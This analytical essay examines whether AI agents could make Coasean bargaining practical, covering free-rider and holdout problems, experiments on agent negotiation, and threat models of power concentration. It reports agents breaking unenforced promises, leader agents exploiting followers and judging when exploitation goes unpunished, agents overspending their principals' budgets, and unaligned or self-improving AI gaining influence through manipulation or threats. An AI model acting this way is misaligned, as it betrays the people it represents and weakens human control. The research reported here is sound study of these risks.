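Rival countries can fail to make a deal because nobody would enforce it. People under the same courts can enforce deals more easily, yet they still leave many worthwhile ones unmade. A factory's smoke, a neighbour's loud music and a truck's fumes are externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision. Governments usually respond with a ban, a limit or a tax. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that the people affected could sometimes do better by paying one another.

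One of Coase's examples was a London court case of 1879. A confectioner's machinery made so much noise that a doctor next door couldn't use his new consulting room, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping would cost the confectioner £300, while moving the consulting room would cost the doctor £200. The confectioner could offer the doctor £250 to move, and each would be £50 better off than if the confectioner obeyed the order. If the court had ruled the other way, the doctor would have moved at his own expense. The consulting room moves either way because moving it costs less than stopping the machinery, and the ruling only determines who pays.

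According to the Coase theorem, if people have clear legal rights and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach the outcome with the greatest total benefit, whoever holds the rights at the start. Real bargaining has transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing the deal. These are low for two neighbours who share a wall, but for a factory and a city they can easily exceed what the deal is worth.

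### A price for driving down the street

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that personal agents could cut these costs so much that Coasean bargaining, in which people settle externalities through private deals, could replace much of today's regulation. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines a person who will tolerate loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, and whose agent can communicate this preference to millions of other agents when it matters.

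Krier's main example is a delivery truck. A family has a child with asthma, so their agent asks a high price for letting diesel trucks into the street. The truck's agent compares the total price with the cost of another route. Suppose the detour costs $3 in time and fuel. If forty households, including the family, ask 5 cents each, the truck pays $2 and drives through. If the family asks $2 instead, the total becomes $3.95 and the truck takes the detour. A neighbour in labour on her way to hospital would pay nothing, because everyone's agent would follow its principal's wish that she get there. Krier objects to bans because they treat trivial and intolerable harms alike.

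Bargaining suits this case well because the truck is easy to detect and can usually take another street, which keeps any household from charging it a ruinous price. But a government still has to decide whether households may charge trucks for using the street or must let them use it for free. Krier calls this a constitutional choice and would leave it to existing law and democratic politics. If the delivery company refuses to pay, a court has to make it pay, though he expects automatic payments to make such cases rare.

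Krier also admits that starting rights affect more than who ends up richer. A poor farmer might accept a small payment to let a factory pollute his land because he needs the cash, even if the harm is greater than the factory's gain. For matters such as a neighbourhood's character, Krier would therefore have agents cast equal votes instead of bidding.

### What gets cheaper and what gets harder

Economists are more guarded about the same prospect. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) agree that agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. An agent doesn't get tired or bored, so it can hold many negotiations at once and start them early. For example, it might start bargaining in January 2026 over a holiday rental for the summer of 2027.

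Agents could also make some neglected market designs practical. For example, economists know how to match workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. The method requires everyone to rank their options, which few people have the patience to do for thousands of jobs. An agent could work out the ranking from its principal's description of what they want.

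Shahidi and colleagues nevertheless leave open whether people would be better off overall. An action that takes no effort can become too common. Job seekers with AI can send a tailored application to every employer, and employers struggle to pick out the good candidates. One reader of Krier's essay similarly argued, in a comment on the Cosmos Institute's website, that some transaction costs are useful because bearing them shows what a person wants. A resident who gives up an evening to speak at a planning meeting probably cares about the building. If her agent can object to every building in the city, the council learns much less from her objection.

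Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to restore some costs, for instance by charging for each post, and sellers to respond to clever shopping agents by making prices harder to compare. Many economists once predicted that the internet would eliminate price differences, but those differences largely persisted.

Paying people for the harm they suffer creates another problem, because one person could pose as many. If a street fee were shared among residents, somebody could invent fifty residents and collect fifty shares. Shahidi and colleagues discuss ways to prove that an account belongs to a unique human, such as iris scans, but these would work only if most people adopted them.

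### Ten thousand residents and one plant

Suppose a plant gains $1 million a year by polluting, and the pollution costs each of 10,000 residents $200, or $2 million in total. The efficient outcome is for the plant to stop. If the residents have a legal right to clean air, it will stop, because it can't afford to compensate them. If the plant has a right to pollute, the residents must pay it to stop. If each paid $150, they could offer $1.5 million. The plant would be $500,000 better off than if it kept polluting, and each resident would gain $50.

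Today the residents would probably never make this offer. The deal is worth $50 to each of them, so it isn't worth making if each person has to spend more than $50 in time and legal fees. Agents could negotiate it for pennies. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition in a nanosecond and giving a polluter a single price, and he is right that cheap negotiation could change the outcome.

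However, it doesn't stop residents from free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that other people pay for. Consider one resident's choice:

| | The others buy clean air | The others don't |
|---|---|---|
| She pays $150 | She gains $50 | She gets a refund |
| She refuses | She gains $200 | Nothing changes |

The plant would still accept the offer without her $150, so an agent that serves only her interests should advise her not to pay. Every neighbour's agent would give the same advice, and if all the neighbours followed it, the plant would go on polluting.

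The residents could agree that nobody pays unless everybody signs. A resident who didn't sign would then go without the clean air. But she could hold out, refusing to sign until the others paid her. The residents' total gain from the deal is $500,000. If she demanded $100,000, the others would still be better off giving her about $10 each. Five such demands would use up the entire gain.

The all-or-nothing rule is also hard to keep. If 9,999 people have signed and one refuses, the rest can replace her share by paying another 1.5 cents each, and they would rather do that than breathe the smoke. Their agents could rewrite the contract in an instant. Since she can predict this, the threat to cancel the deal won't persuade her to sign. The easy negotiation that helps people reach a deal also helps the others go ahead without her.

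In reality, nobody knows that the pollution costs her exactly $200. Her agent has a reason to understate the harm when she has to pay and to exaggerate it when she receives compensation. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that such incentives can prevent worthwhile trades. When a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation secret, and neither is sure that a worthwhile trade exists, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Faster agents don't change that result, because it already assumes that bargaining takes no time, effort or money.

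A government can avoid the free-rider problem here by giving the residents the right to clean air. But if the plant gained $3 million from polluting, the efficient outcome would be for it to pollute and compensate everyone. It would need the consent of all 10,000 residents, and any of them could hold out.

### Pooled offers and a tax on the asking price

Krier addresses this danger in his second main example, in which a developer wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area. The developer's agent has to find a price that every homeowner will accept. If the homeowners value the look of the neighbourhood more than the developer values the site, nothing happens. Otherwise the developer builds and compensates them. (This seems to conflict with his wish to settle neighbourhood character by equal votes, and he doesn't say which method would take precedence.)

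Krier proposes pooling homeowners' offers to stop them from demanding absurd sums. Each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same price for everyone. Krier argues that homeowners then do best by entering their true minimum, because overstating it could prevent the deal and wouldn't increase their payment.

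Pooled bargaining can fail even when a deal would benefit everyone. Suppose there are 100 homeowners and the developer can afford to pay them $3 million in total. Ninety-nine would accept $10,000 each, and one, who would lose her view, wants $50,000. Their minimums add up to $1.04 million, well within the developer's budget. But if everyone must agree and everyone gets the same price, the developer would have to pay each of them $50,000, or $5 million in total, so the deal fails. If the pool instead paid each person what they asked for, everyone would have a reason to ask for more.

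Even with a single price, Krier's claim about padding isn't true of the homeowner with the highest figure, because her figure sets the price. Someone who thinks she might be that homeowner has a reason to exaggerate. The pool could let 90 out of 100 homeowners approve the deal, which would greatly reduce each homeowner's power, but the other ten would then have to accept a price they had refused.

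Krier next suggests taxing the price that people claim, based on an idea of the economist Arnold Harberger. At a tax of 1% a year, an owner who claimed $10 million for a $400,000 house in order to block the building would owe $100,000 a year instead of $4,000. Few people would keep bluffing at that price. But a widower who sincerely wouldn't leave his home for less than $2 million would owe $20,000 a year for stating his true price. In the full version of Harberger's scheme, an owner also has to sell to anyone who offers the claimed price. Owners then have a reason to state their true price only if the tax rate matches the yearly chance that a buyer would pay it, and that chance differs from house to house.

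Krier also wants agents to represent people who would benefit from the building, such as future tenants. A few homeowners often block new housing, and the thousands of people who would have paid lower rents never find out what they lost. Under his plan, a coalition that vetoed a project would have to compensate those people. This would correct a real imbalance, but homeowners who started with a right to refuse would now have to pay to use it. No holdout would volunteer for this or for the tax, so Krier's bargaining clubs can be voluntary, but some authority would have to impose the rules that make them work.

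### When every firm has a reason to defect

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue formally in *The AI Layoff Trap* that free negotiation isn't enough. They study firms that replace workers with AI. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, so all the firms that sell to them lose revenue.

Suppose an industry has ten firms. When one replaces a worker, it saves $30,000 a year, but spending on the industry's products falls by $50,000. That loss is spread evenly, so the other nine firms lose $45,000 between them and the firm that replaced the worker loses only $5,000, for a net gain of $25,000. This gain is the same whatever the other firms do, so every firm replaces a worker. Each then saves $30,000 but loses $50,000 in revenue, leaving it $20,000 worse off.

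In the full model, let s be the saving from automating a task, ℓ the spending lost as a result and N the number of firms. Automation gets harder as a firm does more of it, at a rate k. Each firm then automates this share of its work:

(s − ℓ/N) / k

The share that would give the firms the highest total profit is:

(s − ℓ) / k

As long as both shares lie between 0 and 1, firms automate too much by the difference:

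ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

A monopolist does not automate too much, because it bears the whole loss of spending, but excess automation grows with the number of firms. In one illustrative example with a very large number of firms, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms automate twice as much as would be best for their own profits.

They then consider a proposal close to Krier's, in which an AI agent bargains for each worker. Her agent might win severance pay, which would make replacing her less attractive and let her keep spending. But most of the damage falls on other firms, and her agent isn't negotiating with them. The firms could also bargain with one another. If M of them agreed to maximise their joint profit, the excess would shrink to ℓ(1 − M/N)/k, so only an agreement among all of them would remove it.

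Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't expect such an agreement to form. Each firm would gain by breaking it, and the harm any one firm does is too small to be worth a separate negotiation. Firms can't see how much their rivals have automated, and layoffs are hard to reverse once one has cheated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the main obstacle is each firm's incentives rather than the cost of negotiating.

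Better technology could remove some of these obstacles. A trusted AI auditor might check how much each firm had automated, and a court could fine anyone who broke the agreement. But a firm could still refuse to sign. If nine of the ten firms signed and kept their workers, the tenth could gain $25,000 by replacing a worker, and each of the nine would lose $5,000. The nine would still go ahead without the tenth, just as the residents would without their neighbour, because layoffs at all ten firms would cost each of them $20,000.

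Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax equal to the harm a firm does to other firms. In the example this is $45,000 per job, so a firm that replaced a worker would lose $20,000 instead of gaining $25,000. Unlike a rival firm, a tax authority can demand payroll records.

The conclusion about layoffs depends on displaced workers earning less than before. If they moved to better-paid jobs, their spending would rise and firms would automate too little. The point about bargaining applies more generally, whenever many actors harm one another and each gains from the others' restraint. It applies to Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents if they have to pay for clean air, and it would also apply if a city's drivers tried to clean the air by all agreeing to drive less.

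It barely affects the delivery truck, because the households already have an enforceable right to charge and the truck can't opt out. It also doesn't affect another of Krier's examples, in which a health insurer offers a customer a discount if her agent steers her away from sugary food, because only two parties have to agree and both gain. Krier's approach is most promising for deals like these, between a few identifiable people with settled rights.

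### A government that can't bind itself

All these deals rely on a government to define rights and enforce contracts. Krier acknowledges the economist Daron Acemoglu's objection to a "political Coase theorem", the idea that people could bargain with their rulers in the same way. Acemoglu argues that those who hold power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody can enforce a contract against them.

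Suppose a country produces 100 a year and its ruler takes 60% of it. If the people felt safe enough to invest, it would produce 300. The ruler could promise to take only 30%, which would give the ruler 90 instead of 60 and leave the people with 210 instead of 40. But once they had invested, the ruler could go back to taking 60% and get 180. The people can foresee this, so they don't invest. Their agents could find the better deal in a second but would still have no way to make the ruler's promise believable.

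Krier first replies that agents would make abuses visible, since "it's harder to steal what is clearly priced and publicly recorded". He also wants to automate much of the work of holding governments to account, including auditing, monitoring public spending and detecting corruption.

This answer works well against a dishonest official in a country with working courts, where a judge or an employer can act on the evidence. It is much weaker against a ruler who controls the courts and police. People would know exactly what the ruler had taken, but Ball fears that automation will leave them no way to make the ruler stop. The ruler might also control the auditing software. Krier calls the problem tricky and offers his proposals as countermeasures rather than a solution.

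Krier himself leaves preventing catastrophic attacks to the state rather than to bargaining, because someone who wants to release a pathogen isn't looking for a deal.

### Agents that write their own contracts

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents bargain by having pairs of them play a board game called CT-Bench. Each agent crosses a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares, and gives up a chip of the matching colour for every step. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing.

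Agents can promise to pay for each other's steps later in the game, but nothing enforces these promises. The researchers tested six models on 80 boards, with each model playing against a copy of itself. On average, agents failed to pay for 32% of the steps they had promised to cover. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

In other games, the agents first negotiated a contract. A separate AI turned it into a simple program that transferred chips automatically, and an agent that couldn't hand over the chips it owed scored zero. Contracts raised the pair's combined score from 77% of the maximum to 89%. On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 79% of games, up from 61%.

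Agents with a contract in ordinary language did worse than agents with no contract, and both agents finished in only 46% of their games. An AI judge enforced these contracts, so lack of enforcement doesn't explain the result. The agents' contracts usually didn't cover every step they needed, but agents with a contract in ordinary language proposed fewer extra trades and often cited the contract as a reason to refuse one. Krier's agents would face a similar danger if they treated an incomplete agreement as complete.

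On boards where only one agent needed help, the program contracts raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger agent's. This is generous to the weaker agent, but a person whose agent was the stronger one might reasonably ask why it helped without getting anything in return.

The models were well behind the best available when the study appeared, and the game involved only two players. More importantly, the researchers supplied the enforcement, so the agents didn't have to arrange it. Wyse and colleagues therefore give good evidence that agents can write useful contracts when something reliable enforces them, but they didn't test whether thousands of agents would agree to sign one.

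### People who prefer an adviser

Krier's system would require agents to make very many small deals without asking the people they represent. People may not want that. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Players knew what the chips were worth to themselves but not to the others. Everyone played three games, with a different form of AI help available in each. An adviser suggested a move, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate acted for the player without asking. The same model powered all three, and players could ignore its help.

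When asked which they would use again, 44% of players chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach. The rest wanted none of them. One player liked the adviser because "I still have full control".

Groups with access to the delegate gained the most from trade. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the largest possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this share by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. But the delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help, so the result is only suggestive.

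Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", since people often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions. Players with the adviser altered 29% of the offers they had asked it to draft, more often making the trade smaller than larger. The data only partly support this explanation. Accepted AI-assisted trades were almost as numerous and almost as valuable with the adviser as with the delegate. Most of the difference came from offers that people made without AI, which were better in the delegate games. The delegates may have improved everyone's bargaining, or the better bargainers may have chosen to make their own offers.

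The adviser was also at a disadvantage because the AI took about ten of the 60 seconds players had to make an offer. Still, people's reluctance to delegate matters for Krier's proposal, because a resident who can review one offer from a developer can't review a price for every passing truck.

### Coalitions and their leaders

A coalition of 10,000 residents also needs someone, or something, to act for it. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies what happens when agents hand control to self-interested leaders. An agent on its own loses 1 unit of payoff per round. Agents in a group share that loss, but each follower loses 0.6 units by giving up control. The leader can also exploit any follower by taking 0.4 units from it each round.

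Followers can threaten to leave, but the threat weakens as the group grows. Losing one member raises the leader's share of the cost from 0.33 to 0.50 in a group of three, but only from 0.10 to 0.11 in a group of ten. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculated that, with the experiment's settings, a group needed at least three members to be worth joining, and that one member's threat to leave permanently could keep a leader honest only in groups of up to seven.

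They then ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. In five, all the agents began under one leader, and in the other five they began independently. Exploited followers always left their leader at the next opportunity, though they might be able to return later. In 117 of 200 periods, at least two groups had between three and seven members. But the groups kept changing as they grew, their leaders exploited them, members left and new groups formed.

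Leaders took 92% of the gains from forming groups in the simulations that began with independent agents. In those that began with one leader, they took 104%, so followers as a whole were worse off than if they had stayed alone.

The researchers also gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same decisions that Luna's leaders had faced. Sol chose to exploit additional followers in 42% of cases and Luna in 32%. When only Sol did so, Luna's explanations mostly concerned the long-term losses from members leaving, while Sol's more often mentioned that new or returning members could replace them. A more capable representative may therefore be better at judging when it can get away with exploitation.

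Leaders in the experiment were told to pursue their own interests and had an easy way to exploit followers, so the results don't show how often real representatives would exploit the people they represent. Krier's pooled offer could avoid the problem by using fixed, public rules that leave nothing to a leader's discretion. But a coalition that had to negotiate, respond to surprises and change its demands would need a representative who could use judgement. One member leaving a coalition of 10,000 would hardly matter to that representative, so members would need audits, elections or the ability to leave together.

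### Building the missing machinery

Several of these failures come from missing institutions, which some researchers are trying to design. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, has sketched six tools to help people coordinate. AI facilitators would interview the members of a group and look for a decision they could all accept, while matchmaking systems running in the background would find people with reasons to cooperate. Another system would compare a public institution's statements with its internal records, so that citizens could hold the institution to account without seeing all of those records.

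The other three are closer to the bargaining problems. In automated negotiation, each side's agent would talk to a neutral mediator that could keep what it heard private. The mediator might learn that the developer could pay $3 million and the homeowners would accept $1.04 million, and propose a price in between. Forethought accepts that people would sometimes still gain by misleading the mediator, and hopes to make this rare or unprofitable.

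Cheap AI arbitration would settle disputes over small contracts, with appeals to human reviewers and eventually the courts. This would help if the delivery company refused to pay a $2 street fee, since nobody would go to court over $2. Finally, a confidential auditor could inspect one party's records, answer questions both parties had agreed on, and then delete the data. Firms could use it to prove they had kept an agreement on automation without revealing their business plans to rivals.

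Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation doesn't exist yet, and suggests starting with minor matters such as the office thermostat setting. It also warns that these tools could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. They would make any agreement easier to keep, including one that harms everyone else. Secrecy makes this danger worse, because an auditor that protects a firm's legitimate secrets could also protect a cartel's.

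Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has a programme called *Scaling Trust* with nearly £50 million for tools that let agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. In the programme's thesis, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is "collapsing" Coase's transaction costs, and imagines agents as faithful representatives that find partners, negotiate and check that others have kept their word.

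The programme funds basic research, open-source tools and a testing ground called the Arena. There, agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading, operating machines and selling real products. Teams will compete for a prize pool of several million pounds. ARIA first planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects it to open in early 2027.

The Arena should give much better evidence than a board game about whether agents can make and keep deals while others try to cheat them, but it may show less about why agents would refuse to join a deal. The second version of ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis* removed "AI Game Theory" as a core pillar of the research agenda and added work on the foundations of security. Secure tools would let the 10,000 residents trust that nobody could steal their money or forge their signatures, but each resident would still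 gain most by letting everyone else pay the plant to stop.

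## Do people keep their share of power when everyone has an agent?

An agent can bargain only with what its principal has. The residents near the polluting plant had savings and perhaps a legal right to clean air, so the plant's owner had to take them seriously. Giving everyone an equally good agent today wouldn't guarantee that they would still have something to bargain with in twenty years. One company might own the machines that all the agents run on, some people might buy better agents than others, or employers and governments might stop needing people's work.

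### Access to a system and power over it

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decades that AI should be widely distributed, answered Zuckerberg's essay on the day it appeared. Shimabukuro describes his reply in an ETC Journal article on reactions to the essay. Goertzel shares Zuckerberg's goal but points out that users can be evenly matched with one another while none of them has any power over the system they all depend on. If Meta owns the machines and sets the licence terms for everyone's agent, Meta keeps the power even though people have access, an arrangement Goertzel calls "home ownership in a company town".

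Suppose the tenant and her landlord both use Meta's agent. Neither has an advantage over the other, but Meta can raise the price, stop its agents from handling legal disputes or switch both users to a worse model. The private mode that Zuckerberg promises would keep Meta from reading the tenant's messages, but not from ending the service.

Zuckerberg writes in the Meta essay that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta is therefore giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. This limits his power, but only modestly, because he controls the company, as he acknowledges. The arrangement also gives no vote to the billions of people who would depend on the agents.

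Goertzel's objection is weaker for models that people can run themselves. On the day the essay was published, Meta also released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal computer. Anyone who has downloaded it can keep using it whatever Meta decides, though they may have to compete with people who rent much larger models.

Larger models need data centres, and few companies own those. The law professor Ellen Goodman writes in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together reportedly own more than 70% of the world's computing power for AI, and that Meta is trying to catch up. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, contrasts the 1970s, when computers were becoming smaller and more widely distributed, with today, when AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres.

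Control of the best models is also concentrated, but it is easier to lose than control of data centres, which nobody can copy without buying the chips and the electricity. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, at least at hacking, and anyone can copy an open model almost for free.

### Copying the winner's strategy

People who own little might still keep their share of influence if nobody could use resources better than they could. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines when this would be true. The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move, then follow that strategy and win too. The players can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

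Christiano was building on an argument by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose AIs with their own goals control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%, divided into 99 groups that each have as many resources as the AIs. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AIs can, the AIs and the 99 groups should all end up with equal amounts, and people keep 99%. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous one that wins them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it.

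The same reasoning applies to rich and poor people. If an investor's AI predicts that farmland will soon rise in value, a tenant's equally capable AI can predict it too, and she can invest the same proportion of her savings. She remains much poorer than the investor, but her wealth doesn't shrink relative to the investor's. So even if the assumption holds, it preserves people's shares without making them more equal.

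The assumption compares groups with similar resources, so it is harder to apply when one has far more than the other. If the investor's best strategy is to build a $20 billion chip factory, the tenant can't build a millionth of one with her $20,000. She needs a million partners, and they would have the same problems with holdouts and leaders as a coalition of residents. The stock market partly solves this by letting her buy a tiny share of a factory, as long as its owners are willing to sell.

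The assumption can also fail because alignment is hard. People may have to choose between a very capable AI and one they can trust, a tradeoff that an AI pursuing its own goals doesn't face. Christiano added in the discussion of his post that even after researchers had solved alignment, people might still hand what they owned to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time".

People are also vulnerable because they have bodies. An AI could threaten them with a pathogen that does not harm machines, and they could not use the same strategy against it. It might also persuade them to give up what they own. A loyal agent could warn its principal about manipulation, but the warning would help only if the principal listened.

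Most people also care about the present. Suppose a person and an AI have equal wealth, and the person spends four fifths of it on a good life now and invests the rest for the distant future. The AI invests everything, so it starts with five times as much invested and ends up with five sixths of their combined long-run influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, because both investments grow at the same rate from then on. In a reply to the post, the computer scientist Wei Dai argued that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value, if on reflection they would have wanted to care more about the future.

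Wei Dai's main objection is that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues the user's real interests with superhuman skill, and that an unaligned AI could take advantage of those mistakes. Some winning strategies may also be too complicated for the user to understand, and therefore to approve. Christiano replied that he had in mind instructions like "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", rather than narrow ones such as starting a car company. The AI would be at least as good as any unaligned rival at judging which resources were useful. Wei Dai suspected that this argument relied on two meanings of what a user wants, a narrow one to show that the AI was safe and a much broader one to show that it could compete.

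The dispute matters for the extension-of-will view because the tool and the advocate are on opposite sides of it. A tool does only what its user has decided, so she stays in charge but has only her own judgement to compete with. An advocate with a broad mandate can compete with anyone, but its user has to accept decisions she can't check. People who rely on advocates could therefore keep their share of wealth but lose much of their say in how they get it.

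### What a better agent is worth

Strategy-stealing also requires people's agents to be about as good as anyone else's. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes three ways they may not be: some people may have no agent, a worse one, or fewer of them. A working agent needs both an AI model and software that connects the model to tools and accounts, and few companies provide good versions of that software. Having more agents is an advantage even when they are all equally good. A company that lets 5,000 flats could run an agent on every deposit dispute and use what it learned from each in all the others, while a tenant may have one such dispute in ten years.

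*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an agent's quality matters by having AI agents haggle over the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Nine models played both roles against one another. It then compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Buyers with a weaker agent paid up to about 2% more. Sellers with a weaker agent received 9.5% less on average, and 14% less in the worst case.

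A seller's profit can fall by much more than this. A shopkeeper who pays $80 for an item and sells it for $100 makes $20. If the price falls by 9.5%, the profit falls by nearly half, to $10.50. On the other hand, the averages are in dollars, so a house counts far more than a phone. The weak models were also already old or very small in 2025.

Weak agents also ignored instructions more often. The smallest model in the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Most of these cases involved low budgets, so the buyers who could least afford to overspend were the most likely to do so. When budgets were generous, agents tended to accept the first price within them. Some agents told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price.

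Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a field experiment, found a similar gap between newer models. In December 2025 Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price, and the agents then negotiated without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two of the runs it secretly gave each person a 50% chance of having the small model Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. Employees later exchanged the goods traded in one run, in which everyone had Opus.

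Opus made about two more deals per person than Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was 12 or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices, so users couldn't make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

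People did not notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Competition usually protects customers because they leave a bad product for a better one, which they can't do if they don't know theirs is bad. The participants were volunteers at a company that sells both models, trading mostly cheap things with colleagues, so the size of the gap may not carry over to rents and wages.

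In other experiments, the stronger agent didn't always win. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports no consistent relation between a model's size and its results, except among Google's Gemini models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulated bargaining in supply chains, OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.2 tended towards balanced deals, while two smaller OpenAI models favoured the buyer more when there was more money to divide. A company that bought the best model for its purchasing department might therefore get a smaller share than with a weaker one. In the chip-trading experiment where people could choose an adviser, a coach or a delegate, Zhu, Thain and colleagues found that autonomous agents didn't exploit players who traded without help.

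These results fit together if a model's advantage depends partly on what its developer trained it to do. A capable model that tends to be fair will split the difference, but a landlord's agent may not have that tendency. Once companies train agents to win negotiations, the gap that Anthropic found seems a better guide to the outcome than the balanced deals. The market can also matter more than either agent. If the landlord owns every flat near the tenant's workplace, even a brilliant agent won't get her a low rent. In the MERIT tests, every model got worse results as a buyer when it faced a monopoly.

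Small losses on each purchase can become a large loss of power. Suppose someone earns $50,000 a year, spends $45,000 and saves the rest. If a weaker agent costs her 2% on everything she buys, she loses $900 a year, or 18% of what she could have saved. Savings give people a stake in farmland and factories, so she would build up her stake that much more slowly than an otherwise identical person with a better agent. She doesn't haggle over most purchases today, so this would happen only if agents came to negotiate nearly every price.

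*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) says that well-equipped agents could come to dominate others, but that it is an open question whether this would be worse than existing inequality. It also expects agents to weaken the power that online platforms hold over their users. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer is better off with a mediocre agent than with none, even if her landlord's is better. Whether the gap between them narrows depends on how wide it was before. The paper also mentions two remedies, a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials would help in a market with many sellers, but a landlord with a superior agent has no reason to agree to an evenly matched negotiation.

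### One per cent of the world's computing power

Differences of a few per cent between agents would erode people's power slowly, but Zuckerberg describes how they could lose it quickly. He writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that doesn't let its AI direct substantial computing power towards self-improvement will fall behind. But such an AI might learn to get "100x or more intelligence out of each gigawatt". A project with a small fraction of the world's computing power could then have more effective power than everyone else combined, and become the single superintelligence he fears.

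Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and one project has a single unit. If it makes that unit 100 times as effective, it has the equivalent of 100 units against everyone else's 99. With two units it would have 200 against 98, or about two thirds of the total. In general, a project that has a share f of the world's computing power and makes it g times as effective has this share of the effective total:

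gf / (gf + 1 − f)

| Project's share of computing power | 10 times as effective | 100 times as effective | 1,000 times as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

As a remedy, Zuckerberg proposes that Meta and other leading laboratories and cloud companies that share his aims build a great deal of computing power together. They would use enough of it for AI self-improvement to stay competitive, and commit "the significant majority" to people's individual goals.

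However, people could have most of the machines and still not direct most of the intelligence. If 90% of the world's computing power served people's goals and 10% went into a self-improving AI that used it 100 times as well, people would direct only about 8% of the effective total. They would keep a majority only if self-improvement got less than 1% of the computing power. A company with 17.5% of the world's computing power, the average for the four in Goodman's article, could keep Zuckerberg's promise and still upset the balance. If it put just a ninth of its machines into self-improvement, about 2% of the world's total, they would provide about twice the effective computing power of all the other machines on Earth, including the ones its own customers were using.

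The remedy can work if companies quickly give people's agents the same improvements. If all the machines became 100 times as effective, people would be back to 90%. Zuckerberg writes that AI companies copy and absorb one another's innovations within months. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly the leader improves. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, better algorithms had been cutting the computation needed to train a model of a given quality to about a third each year. At that rate, a project six months ahead of everyone else would be only 1.7 times as efficient, so with 2% of the world's computing power it would have 3.4% of the effective total.

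To be 100 times as efficient with the same six-month lead, the project would have to improve its algorithms about eight times as fast. That may be feasible, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI researchers to speed up technological progress in general by a factor of ten or more. A project could also lengthen its lead by keeping its discoveries secret and releasing nothing that others could study.

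Zuckerberg considers that several laboratories might achieve self-improvement at around the same time, so that their AIs check one another, but he doubts that people can count on those AIs to be benevolent. If three laboratories each have 2% of the world's computing power and make it 100 times as effective, each will have 29% of the effective total, and everyone else together will have less than 14%. No laboratory could overrule the other two, but power would be balanced among three laboratories instead of among people.

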